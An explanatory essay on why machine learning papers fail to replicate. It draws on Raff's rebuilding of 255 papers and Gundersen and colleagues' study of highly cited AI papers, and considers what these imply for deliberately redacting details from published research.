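# Which missing details block the replication of machine learning papers, and what this implies for withholding them on purpose

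## What does it take to repeat a machine learning result, and what can a paper leave out?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers in the field mostly publish experiments in which they train a program (a "model"), test it on examples that were not used in training, and report a score. Other researchers may then try to obtain the result themselves, which is called a replication, to find out whether the score is real or whether the method would work for them too.

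A replication depends on what the original researchers wrote down or released. Papers are short and the programs behind them are long, so papers leave out many details, usually unintentionally. Some researchers now omit details on purpose, because they fear misuse of the result or because the details are worth money. Much of the evidence on whether this could prevent replication comes from the unintentional omissions.

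### From raw images to a score

Training an image classifier is a simple experiment that still has all the usual parts. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced a widely used design called the residual network, describes one such experiment. It uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". The network has to give the right label to photographs that were not used in training. The description is fairly thorough for its few paragraphs, but anyone rebuilding the experiment still has to fill in missing details at nearly every step.

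Shenouda and Bajwa (2021) warn in *A Guide to Computational Reproducibility in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that slightly different versions of standard datasets circulate online and can give different results.

Data preparation comes next, which means selecting, cleaning, transforming and splitting data before training and testing. The authors subtracted the average image from every image, added a four-pixel border to each training image, and randomly cropped the enlarged image or its mirror image back to the original size. They don't say what filled the border, which could have been zeros or a reflection of the image's edge. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) preferred reflection for a later recipe on the same dataset because it worked better.

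The data split divides a dataset into parts for training, tuning and testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the paper held back 5,000 of the training images to choose the training schedule. It does not list which 5,000, and it is not quite clear whether the final networks were trained on the remaining 45,000 or on all 50,000.

The algorithm gets the most space in a paper because it is what the researchers wanted to present. For example, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" describes a network in which a small stack of layers computes a function F of its input x. The network then adds the input back, so the output is y = F(x) + x. The paper gives the number of layers, the size of each, and where the input is added back.

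They also list the hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training. Each training batch contained 128 images. The learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the network's internal numbers (its weights), started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 after 32,000 batches and 0.001 after 48,000. Training stopped after 64,000 batches. Shenouda and Bajwa note that researchers do not always describe how they searched for such values.

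"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" includes a training detail that a shorter paper might well have left out. Its 110-layer network was trained at a learning rate of 0.01 for roughly the first 400 batches, and the rate was then raised to 0.1. According to a footnote, a network that starts at 0.1 does no better than guessing for several passes through the data, but ends up about as accurate. A reader who did not know this could easily have decided that their program was broken and given up.

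Chance affects training through the starting weights, the order of the images and the random crops. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that someone can repeat a run exactly. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" gives no seed. For its 110-layer network, it instead reports the best and average results of five training runs.

The paper's description of this experiment mentions two graphics processors but names no software. The omission matters because the network uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals according to their average over a batch. With 128 images spread over two processors, that average could cover all 128 or only the 64 on each processor, and the description does not specify which. This is a code-level detail, meaning a choice that appears in the program but that the paper leaves out or treats as minor.

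The last component is the evaluation code, which turns a model's outputs into the reported score. The authors showed the network each test image once, unaltered. Jordan's program averages the network's answers over six shifted and mirrored views of each image, which raises the accuracy of the same trained network. A replicator who does not know which scoring method produced a number may mistake a difference in scoring for a failure to train the model properly.

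*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and lists 41 design decisions, in six groups, that can lead to irreproducible results.

| Group | Decisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 8 | weak methods chosen for comparison; more tuning for the favoured method; a hypothesis written after the results |
| Algorithm | 6 | random starting weights; order of the data; method of searching for hyperparameters |
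| Implementation | 7 | random seed; software version; type of processor; order of parallel calculations |
| Observation | 7 | preprocessing; random changes to training data; data splits; test data leaking into training |
| Evaluation | 6 | selective reporting; no estimate of error; unsuitable statistical tests |
| Documentation | 7 | missing steps; vague implementation details; no access to code or data; dead links |

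The list includes both missing details, such as an unstated data split, and faults in the study itself, such as a weak comparison. The authors could specify the split in a sentence or a file. If the comparison is weak, outsiders with a complete description of the study could obtain the same number and still reject the conclusion, so some failed replications have nothing to do with missing details.

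### Rerunning and rebuilding

Outsiders can try to replicate a result in two ways. In a rerun, they execute the authors' code on the original data. In an independent reproduction, they write their own code, without using the authors' code, to check the paper's claims.

Researchers have no settled terms for these kinds of repetition. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) follows the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in calling the rerun "reproducibility" and the rebuild "replicability". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls work with new code on the same data "robust" and uses "replicable" for work with new data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) uses one word for all of these. A claim that a paper is reproducible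 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the outsiders had to work with.

The two kinds of attempt also test different things. A rerun checks whether the released program yields the reported number. It can fail for mundane reasons, such as a changed library or missing instructions for the order in which to run the scripts, and it can succeed even if the paper misdescribes the program. Gundersen points out that if outsiders run the same program on the same hardware, the only change is who runs it. An independent reproduction checks whether the written account is good enough to work from and whether the result holds when the program is different.

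Gundersen sorts replications into four levels by what the original authors have shared:

- **R1 Description:** text only. Outsiders must write the code and find or collect the data.
- **R2 Code:** text and code. Outsiders must find or collect the data.
- **R3 Data:** text and data. Outsiders must write the code.
- **R4 Experiment:** text, code and data.

CIFAR-10 is public, so someone with only the residual network paper works at R3. (An earlier scheme by Gundersen and a co-author has three levels in the reverse order, with R1 for the fullest sharing, which can confuse anyone comparing papers from different years.) The levels are coarse. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) points out that "shared" code may be a skeleton that does not run, and shared data may lack the splits or the preprocessing.

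Sharing less makes replication harder, but it also makes a successful replication more informative. If outsiders confirm a result with new code and new data, the result does not depend on a quirk of the original program. R1 and R3 matter most for the question of withholding, because an author who withholds the code has already ruled out a rerun, and the remaining question is whether outsiders can reproduce the result independently.

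### What counts as success

Whether a replication succeeded depends on whether the goal was to match the reported number, confirm the main conclusion or get a working model. Suppose an outsider rebuilds the 110-layer network and it mislabels 6.7% of the test images. The original five runs had a best error rate of 6.43%, an average of 6.61% and a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The outsider has missed the headline figure of 6.43%, but 6.7% is well within the spread of the original runs. The result also supports the paper's main conclusion, that adding the input back lets very deep networks learn, because an ordinary network of the same depth got more than 60% wrong. And the outsider now has a working image classifier.

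Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of success. An experiment is outcome reproducible if outsiders get the same raw outputs, which here means the same label for each of the 10,000 test images. Nobody can check this unless the authors published their model's labels. An experiment is analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis, here a comparison of error rates, leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if outsiders analyse their results differently and still reach that conclusion. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly distinguishes whether results hold under technically, statistically or conceptually identical conditions.

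Official definitions are vaguer. The ACM requires that outsiders obtain a paper's "main results", and the US National Academies require "consistent" results. In their review, Gundersen and colleagues object that neither phrase is precise enough to separate a successful replication from a failed one. Researchers have therefore set their own thresholds in individual studies, such as a minimum share of a paper's claims that must hold.

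These definitions do not quite fit someone who only wants a method that works. A company copying a rival's technique, or a person who means to misuse it, has no reason to care about the second decimal of an error rate or whether the comparison with older methods was fair. A version that a careful study records as a failure might be good enough for them, so failure rates from replication studies could overstate how much protection a missing detail gives. The rates could also understate it if only top performance is useful, because a rebuilt version that supports the paper's conclusion may still be too weak.

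### Three kinds of evidence

The direct way to learn which missing details matter is to rebuild the experiments in published papers and record what got in the way. These attempts show what failed but seldom prove why, because a paper tends to have several gaps at once, the replicators have limited time, and their own code may contain bugs. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) allow that where they could not produce any result from an article's text, the article may have lacked detail or they may have lacked the knowledge to follow it. Part of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners use it but do not write it down, so a specialist might have succeeded with the same text.

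A cleaner method is to change one detail and hold everything else fixed. For an earlier paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained many networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. In the 2024 paper, Jordan added each feature of the training recipe to a plain baseline and also removed it from the finished version, to see how far its effect depended on the other features. Experiments like these measure how sensitive a result is to a detail, but not whether a reader could have guessed the right value. A badly wrong learning rate can ruin a training run, but a practitioner can try a handful of common values, so leaving the number out of a paper might add only an afternoon of work. Nobody could guess a random seed, but a reader who wants only the conclusion may never need it.

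The remaining approach is an audit, in which researchers use a checklist to record which details each of a large number of papers contains. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) did this for 400 papers from two AI conferences, looking for items such as pseudo-code, test data, hardware and the experimental set-up with its hyperparameters. Audits can cover far more papers than anyone could rebuild, and they show what authors habitually leave out. But Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to reproduce any results, and they concede that a set-up they marked as documented may lack the detail needed to run it. Some of their criteria were also strict about wording; for example, a hypothesis counted only if the authors explicitly called it one.

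A missing detail blocks replication only if it affects the result and is hard for outsiders to guess or find by searching. No single kind of study measures all of this. Audits measure how often a detail is missing, and experiments that change one detail measure its effect on the score. Only replication attempts test whether people can fill in what is missing, but several details are usually missing at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

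### Omission and redaction

An omission is a detail that authors leave out without meaning to prevent replication. One reason is lack of space. Shenouda and Bajwa describe another, which is that tuning, random numbers and preprocessing look superfluous because they have little to do with the finding that authors want to report. Gundersen adds that prose is a "poor replacement for code", however much room there is.

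A redaction is a detail that authors leave out on purpose so that others cannot easily repeat the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At the "Public with redactions" level, researchers publish their work but withhold the prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to someone's capabilities, and they log their reasons. At other levels, they share the material only with vetted replicators, or register the restriction now and release the material once the risk has fallen.

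*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how vulnerable AI search is to manipulation, withholds some details on purpose. It includes the measurements, which the authors expect to help defenders more than manipulators, but omits the templates for generating content and other tools that would make misuse easier. The authors may later release some more material so that others can verify the findings without receiving a usable method.

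Accidental omissions from papers might help predict the effects of deliberate redactions. In both cases, outsiders lack some of what they need to repeat a published result, and researchers have already recorded how outsiders fare when the omission is accidental. The inference is loose, because authors tend to omit what they consider minor, while someone redacting a paper would remove what seemed most necessary.

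## What did one researcher learn from trying to rebuild 255 papers?

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes working alone to rebuild 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without consulting the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. When he and his colleagues later reviewed 101 papers on the reliability of machine learning research, they called this kind of work "highly understudied" and described no large effort other than his.

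Raff's study was a by-product of writing JSAT, a library of machine learning algorithms. He kept notes on the papers he implemented because an earlier project had taught him how hard it is to fix a bug once the source of a method is forgotten. He tried to reproduce the papers between 2012 and 2017. He later recorded 26 features of each paper, from the number of tables to whether it "looks intimidating", and tested which were associated with success.

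### What counted as a success

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if code he had written himself, with standard libraries where needed, confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about exact numbers. A 300-fold speed-up would pass where the paper reported 700-fold, because both are in the hundreds and such figures depend heavily on how efficiently each method is programmed. If a paper ranked its method against others, his version had to match at least 90% of the rankings. As a last resort he accepted results within 10% of the published ones, and he judged outputs such as generated images by eye. One reviewer called the definition vague in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the paper.

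To keep his attempts independent, Raff excluded papers by friends, colleagues and advisers, and any paper whose released code he had seen before he succeeded. If he got stuck on a paper and read its code, the paper dropped out of the sample, though it would probably have been a failure. The success rate could therefore be somewhat too high, especially for papers with released code.

### How the tests work

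Raff counted hyperparameters, for example, as stated if the paper gave the final values, or gave both the method of choosing them and the range searched. Of the 255 papers, 55 did neither. Raff reproduced 21 of those 55, whereas the overall success rate of 63.5% would predict about 35 if stating hyperparameters were unrelated to success.

A chi-squared test adds up such gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E) over all the categories:

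χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum for hyperparameters is about 23. If there were no real relationship, the probability of getting a sum that large by chance, called the p-value, would be about eight in a million. For numerical features, such as tables per page, Raff used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the papers by the feature and checks whether the reproduced ones tend to rank higher or lower.

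Ten of the 26 features had a p-value below 0.05, but with that many tests, one or two would be expected to pass by chance. Eight remain significant after dividing the threshold by 26, a common but rather strict correction. The other two, the number of equations per page (p = 0.004) and the number of tables per page (p = 0.010), deserve less weight.

The counts in Raff's appendix give these success rates:

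| Feature | Category | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | One | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Hyperparameters | Stated | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| | Partly stated | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| | Not stated | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Pseudocode | None | 58 of 79 | 73% |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
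| | Ordinary | 67 of 102 | 66% |
| | Close to real code | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Emphasis | Empirical | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| | Balanced | 65 of 91 | 71% |
| | Theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| Computing needed | Desktop | 135 of 213 | 63% |
| | Consumer graphics card | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| | Server | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Authors' code | Released | 92 of 136 | 68% |
| | Not released | 70 of 119 | 59% |

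### Readability and hyperparameters

Readability had by far the smallest p-value, but the word is a little misleading. Raff measured it by counting how many times he had read a paper before he felt that he had implemented the whole algorithm and had only bugs left to find. Later authors sometimes miss this. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for easier checks on published results, describe readability as clear implementation details and informative pseudocode. Those could plausibly affect the number of readings Raff needed, but they are not what he measured as readability.

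The definition makes the result partly circular. People reread a paper when their program doesn't work, so a paper that is hard to reproduce will take more readings however well it is written. The result therefore doesn't show that editing could move a paper from 19% to 100%. Still, a paper that leaves out what the reader needs should also take more readings, and Raff found some indirect evidence for this. The papers in the lowest group were about three to six pages shorter, on average, than those in the other groups. He suspects that page limits lead authors to cut implementation details. Appendices did not seem to make up for this, since having one was not related to readability or success.

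The hyperparameter result is easier to interpret, because anyone can check whether a paper states its settings. Raff's attempts succeeded almost twice as often when the paper stated them as when it did not. A much smaller study by Gundersen and colleagues did not find an association between missing hyperparameters and failure. Raff also reproduced 21 of the 55 papers that omitted them, so omitting them was not enough by itself to prevent replication. Authors who report their settings may also be more careful in other ways, which would raise the success rate of their papers even if the settings were easy to guess.

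### Pseudocode, mathematics and computing power

Pseudocode describes an algorithm in the form of a program but without the strict grammar of a programming language. Papers with no pseudocode were replicated about as often as papers with ordinary pseudocode. Papers with what Raff calls "step-code", a short list of high-level steps that refer the reader to other parts of the paper, were replicated less often. Half of them were also in the lowest readability group. His explanation is that authors who use no pseudocode have to describe the procedure properly in the text, whereas a list of steps can look complete when it isn't. So how detailed a paper looks is a poor guide to whether someone can build from it.

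Raff reproduced papers with a theoretical emphasis much less often than empirical ones, and papers with more equations per page somewhat less often. The papers that needed only one reading averaged 2.25 equations per page, while the groups that needed more readings averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. He also succeeded less often with algorithms that took more code to implement, reproducing 80% of those that took up to 500 lines and 47% of those that took more than 1,500.

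Raff could not rebuild any of the ten papers that needed a cluster of linked computers, although he had access to one. He could not tell whether the cluster software was immature or the papers left out how the machines were connected and how the work was divided among them. He rebuilt an unusually high share of the papers that needed a graphics card, perhaps because libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow now supply much of the code that a replicator once had to write. If so, the same omission can become less of an obstacle as common tools improve.

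### Released code made little difference to rebuilding

Papers whose authors had released code did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). Raff never used the released code, so the result shows whether authors who release code also write more complete papers, not whether code helps a replicator. He could imagine it going either way, since such authors might care more about replication or might leave the details to the code. In his 2020 essay for The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff recalls that about half of those who commented at the conference had been sure there would be a relationship, and the other half thought it obvious that there would be none.

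Raff later argued with Farris, in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), that released code can hide the gaps in a paper. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method from 2013 for turning words into lists of numbers. Researchers studied and reused the original program, or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program's steps differ from those in the paper. As far as Raff and Farris know, nobody has reproduced word2vec independently. They suggest that if the code had stayed private, failed attempts to reproduce the method would have pushed its authors to correct the description. They admit that this is opinion and that they aren't sure how to test it. The example does show that a method can become widely used while its written description remains inadequate, so a paper's influence isn't evidence that outsiders could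 have rebuilt the method from the text.

The sources conflict on whether public data is related to successful reproduction. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) lists it among the features with a significant relationship in the earlier tests. But the appendix to the 2019 paper reports 138 successes among 213 papers with public data (65%) and 24 among 41 without (59%), a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.558).

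### When the authors answered questions

For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors with questions about how to reproduce their results. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors never did (4%). Whether the authors replied predicted success better than any other single feature.

These 50 papers were not typical. Of the 205 whose authors he did not contact, he reproduced 139, or 68%, though a few of the 205 may have been papers for which he wanted help but could not find a working address. Among the 50, the rate was only 46%, even counting the papers whose authors replied. People tend to write to authors when they are stuck, so the 4% most likely describes papers he had already failed to reproduce once. It is not a general success rate for papers whose authors don't reply.

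Raff's 63.5% is the final success rate for all 255 papers, including 22 successes that followed a reply from an author. Without those 22, Raff reproduced 140 papers, so at least 140 of the 255 (about 55%) could be rebuilt without the authors' help. Raff did not measure a rate before contacting authors, but some later papers treat 63.5% as if it were that rate. Gundersen and colleagues write that reproducibility rose from 63.5% to 84% after Raff contacted authors, and Hicsonmez and colleagues similarly say that it increases to 85% when authors help.

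If the 26 papers had fared like the 24 without replies, about one of them would have succeeded, so the replies account for some 21 successes. That estimate is probably too high. Raff points out that a reply may have made him more motivated to continue, and that a conversation can go beyond anything that would fit in a paper, in which case the benefit is real but does not come from filling one specific gap. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* adds that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. Raff also counted any reply to any email, so his figures do not distinguish replies that supplied a missing formula from those that only offered encouragement.

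I would still expect a good part of the effect to be genuine -- 

an author can settle in one line what a replicator might spend weeks guessing at. The contrast with other sciences is interesting here. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* notes that large replication projects elsewhere saw no similar improvement when the original authors took part, and raises the possibility that machine learning has a reporting problem more than a problem with false results. For withholding, that would mean that the knowledge usually exists and sits with the authors, and that an author who redacts a paper also has to stop answering questions about it.

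### Why the attempts failed

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, and says that he should have. Looking back, he recalls four main causes:

1. The notation or language was unclear, so that he could not tell what some part of the algorithm did.
2. The paper left out a step or its details.
3. The paper gave a formula to minimise but not its gradient, the set of slopes that tells the program which way to adjust the model. Deriving it again was sometimes hard, and his version did not match the results.
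4. The paper omitted a hyperparameter or a similarly "minor" detail that made a big difference.

He rarely suspected that a result was false. The list is useful because he had met these problems many times, but it has no counts, and he may have remembered the most annoying cases best. It also relies on his diagnosis, which could be wrong if he missed a bug.

A search over possible values can fix only the last cause. If a step is missing, the replicator may not know what to search for.

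### From whether to how long

One of the successes took four and a half years of on-and-off work. If Raff had stopped after four years, he would have recorded a failure. He therefore suggested treating replication as a question of how long it takes. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had only partly released and that was then being replicated. A NeurIPS reviewer had also asked how long the attempts took, and Raff credits that reviewer with prompting the 2021 paper.

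The 2021 paper uses survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here the clock starts when Raff begins work on a paper, and the event that stops it is a successful reproduction. The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at time t among the cases where it has not happened yet. If T is the time that a paper takes,

λ(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

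Suppose 50 papers are still unfinished after 30 days and Raff finishes one of them the next day. The hazard on that day is roughly 1 in 50, or 2% per day. A high hazard here means papers are replicated quickly, so it is a good result, unlike in medicine.

A failed replication has no finishing time. If someone gives up after 300 days, we know only that replicating the paper would have taken longer than that, if it could be done at all. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Leaving it out would make replication look too fast, and recording 300 days as the finishing time would be false. Survival analysis counts the paper among the unfinished ones until day 300 and then removes it from that count.

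Raff combined these ideas with the Cox model, in which a paper's features multiply a shared baseline hazard:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, each β is its estimated weight, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, at any moment, a paper with the feature is twice as likely to be finished next as an otherwise similar paper without it, and a ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

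The method's main attraction is that the baseline λ₀(t) can stay unknown. Each time Raff finishes a paper, the calculation compares its features with those of all the papers that were still unfinished at the same age. The baseline is the same for all of them at that age, so it cancels out. The estimated weights are the ones that best explain which paper came next, over all the successes.

### What the times show

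Raff could work out how long 90 of the 162 successful replications took, using start dates from his reference software and end dates from the public history of his code. The median was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, because most papers went quickly but some took months or years. These are calendar days, and he was often working on other things, so two months could have been a few weekends of work.

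For the number of readings needed, the hazard ratios were:

| Readings needed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| One | 4.46 |
| Two or three | 2.70 |
| Four or five | 0.85 |
| Six or more | 0.27 |

The published standard errors imply a range of roughly 2.1 to 9.2 for the first group and 0.17 to 0.44 for the last, so the groups are far apart even with that much uncertainty. But the circularity is worse here than in the 2019 tests, because someone who keeps a paper at hand for a year has more chances to reread it.

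Raff interprets the hazard ratio of 4.46 as a 4.46-fold reduction in time, which is strictly correct only if the baseline hazard is constant. With a constant hazard, the median time would be about 69% of the mean, but among his successes it was 24%. A mixture of easy and hard papers could produce the same skew, so this doesn't prove that the hazard changed. Still, it is safer to use the ratios to measure which papers tended to finish first than to predict how many days would be saved.

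The larger problem is that Raff had no data on how long he spent on the 93 failures. He assumed that he had spent at least as long on each as on an average success, and assigned each one 218.8 days. In an appendix to the preprint, Raff (2020) repeated the analysis with 53.5 days instead. The results for readability and pseudocode held up, though the p-value for the difficulty of the algorithm rose from 0.03 to 0.07. This is somewhat reassuring, but both versions assign every failure the same time, and he may have dropped some within a week and struggled with others for years.

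The Cox model also assumes that papers which leave the comparison early had the same prospects as similar papers that stayed in. That assumption is doubtful, because people usually abandon a paper when it is going badly. The survival analysis leaves out 72 successes because they had no dates, so failures make up about half of its data, compared with 36% of the full sample.

### The hyperparameter result disappears and comes back

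In the 2019 analysis, stating hyperparameters was strongly linked to successful replication. But in the Cox model, the hazard ratio was 1.03 for papers that stated them, which is almost no effect, and 0.87 for papers that did not (p = 0.49 for the feature).

Raff then fitted a more flexible model, which replaces the weighted sum with many decision trees. Trees can represent effects that apply only in some circumstances, for example if hyperparameters mattered for complicated algorithms but not for simple ones. He compared the models by concordance, the share of pairs of papers that a model puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, while the simple model scored 0.73 and the trees scored 0.80. He used a technique called SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the trees' predictions, and whether a paper stated its hyperparameters was again among the features that mattered.

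These results do not have to conflict. The 2019 test examined hyperparameters alone, whereas the Cox model estimates their effect with readability and the other variables held fixed. If a missing setting forces someone to read a paper six times, the resulting delay is counted under readability, which leaves little effect for hyperparameters. Alternatively, hyperparameters may never have mattered much, and careful authors may just state them more often. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

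A ratio near 1 also isn't good evidence of no effect. Given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, and the model estimates 34 weights from only 90 successes. Raff also had to add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, because the calculation did not converge without it. He warns that this means the p-values are not technically accurate.

The tree-based result has its own weakness. SHAP shows how much a model relies on a feature, which is different from showing that the feature affects replication, and there is no standard significance test behind it. My reading -- 

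and it is no more than a reading -- is that leaving out hyperparameters probably slows replicators down, by an amount that this data cannot pin down, and that it seldom stops them by itself.

The trees also gave a different result for released code, linking it to faster reproduction even though Raff had not looked at the code. He suspects the reason is psychological: he worked harder on a paper when the release made him more confident that the result was real. If he is right, part of what a replicator gains from an open paper is confidence that the effort will succeed, and a redacted paper from a trusted laboratory could provide that too.

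### One person's record

Raff made every attempt in both papers himself. He could not reproduce any of the six Bayesian papers or the four on fairness, but he reproduced 27 of the 28 on deep learning. In The Gradient, he says he does not believe that Bayesian and fairness research are irreproducible. His training may also explain part of the result for theoretical papers. In an appendix, he writes that he had avoided most advanced mathematics courses and came to rely on implementing algorithms to understand them. A mathematician might have found the equations helpful but struggled with the engineering.

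Raff chose the papers himself, mostly for his software library and his own interests. Those interests leaned towards older methods such as nearest neighbours, linear models and kernel methods, and a NeurIPS reviewer called the biased sample the study's main weakness. Some of the algorithms were so well known that others had already reproduced them many times, and Raff could learn from lecture notes as well as from the paper. A reader of a new and deliberately incomplete paper would have no lecture notes or earlier reproductions to consult.

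In The Gradient he calls his success rate a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. That is fair for the papers he failed on, but the lecture notes and the rule that removed papers once he had seen their code bias the rate upward. The rate for an average machine learning paper could therefore be higher or lower than 63.5%. Outsiders can't check the individual verdicts, because Raff (2019) removed the papers' titles from the public data release, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible ML*, to avoid shaming anyone over what might have been his own failure.

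Better data would require many more people to record their hours and the reasons for each failure as they work. *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (2023) proposes identifying the factors that make up the effort of reproducing a paper, so that journals and conferences could take it into account. Raff estimates that repeating his own exercise properly would take 125 participants working under the same conditions for eight years, or a thousand person-years.

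## Which gaps separated failed from successful replications of highly cited AI studies?

Raff did not record why each attempt failed. Gundersen and colleagues provide some of this information in a much smaller study. They tried to replicate highly cited AI papers, used the original code where they could find it, and noted the problems they met.

### Thirty papers, up to 40 hours each

The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30, including the paper on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because a replication would have required new data or special hardware. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22. They did not contact the authors because they believed the documentation should contain everything needed for a replication.

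The team found both code and data for seven of the 22 papers. They mostly reran the existing code for these, although they sometimes had to write missing parts. They found only data for the other 15, so they had to attempt an independent reproduction.

The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so a single paper could contain from one to 68 experiments. An experiment counted as reproduced if it gave the same output or supported the same conclusion. A paper was a success if the team reproduced every experiment it completed, a partial success if it reproduced only some, and a failure if it reproduced none. If the team could not complete any experiment, it recorded "no result".

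| Available to the team | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore reproduced 11 of the 22 papers at least partly: six of the seven with code and five of the 15 without.

The preprint also lists a verdict for each paper, but these verdicts don't match the totals in the table. For example, the list includes only one full success and counts a paper on classifying hyperspectral images as a failure, even though none of the completed experiments disagreed with the original results. Applying the team's definitions to the percentages listed for each paper gives exactly the totals in the table, so the totals are more reliable than the verdicts.

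Those definitions are lenient. A paper on measuring image quality counts as a success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and got a matching result. A paper on an optimisation algorithm counts as a partial success although about seven of the eight experiments the team completed disagreed with the original. The team finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code. Still, one matching experiment may be enough for someone who only wants a working method.

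### Did shared code make the difference?

The success rates were 86% with code (six of seven papers) and 33% without (five of 15), but both samples are small. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a count, is about 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without, so the two ranges overlap. If the 11 successes had fallen among the 22 papers at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time according to Fisher's exact test, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

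The contrast is sharper for full successes. Replication fully succeeded for five of the seven papers with code and one of the 15 without (p ≈ 0.004). This comparison deserves some caution because nobody specified it in advance, and because rerunning code is an easier test than reproducing a result independently.

The time limit also affects the results. Ten of the papers without code ended in failure or no result, and the team ran out of time on seven of them. (The team recorded the full 40 hours even when the real obstacle was a lack of computing power.) Many of Raff's successes took months, so a longer limit might well have turned some of these failures into successes. The team blamed unclear text for only two of the five papers without any result, one on recognising the same person in different camera images and one on diagnosing faults in machinery.

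Missing code therefore made replication harder but didn't always prevent it. Without code or help from the authors, a small team that did not specialise in most of these topics still reproduced a third of the papers at least partly, in a working week each. Having the code didn't guarantee success either. For one paper on aligning images, the team had the authors' code and completed about 24 of the 31 experiments, but none of the results matched those in the paper.

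### Problems with the data and problems with the code

The team recorded 69 problems of 20 types. Half of the 22 papers failed, if "no result" counts as failure, so a problem that had nothing to do with the outcome should turn up in failed papers about half the time. These are the more common or more telling types:

| Problem | Papers | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset found online did not match the one described | 5 | 5 |
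| Data split not described | 4 | 4 |
| Code shared only in a form that nobody could read | 2 | 2 |
| Preprocessed or augmented data not shared | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Ambiguous description of the method | 5 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Hyperparameters or experiment settings not given | 6 | 2 |
| Code shared for the method but not for the experiment | 5 | 1 |
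| Unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
| Random seed or random number generator not specified | 4 | 0 |

Problems with the data were the most consistent sign of failure. Gundersen and colleagues usually looked for a dataset by name, and in five cases the version they found did not match the paper's description. All five of those replications failed, as did all four in which the paper did not explain the data split. They conclude that properly documenting data matters more than properly documenting code, as long as the authors share the code.

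That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If failures were random, the chance that all five papers with a mismatched dataset would fail is about 1.8%, and the chance that all four with an unexplained split would fail is about 4.5%. With 20 types of problem, coincidences this unlikely would not be very surprising.

The data problems are also hard to separate from the lack of code. Only one paper with shared code failed, so at least four of the five mismatched datasets and at least three of the four unexplained splits must belong to papers without code, most of which failed anyway. If all nine do, the probabilities rise to about 8% and 15%. This overlap is to be expected, because code normally loads and splits the data, so a team that has the code may never notice that the paper doesn't explain the split.

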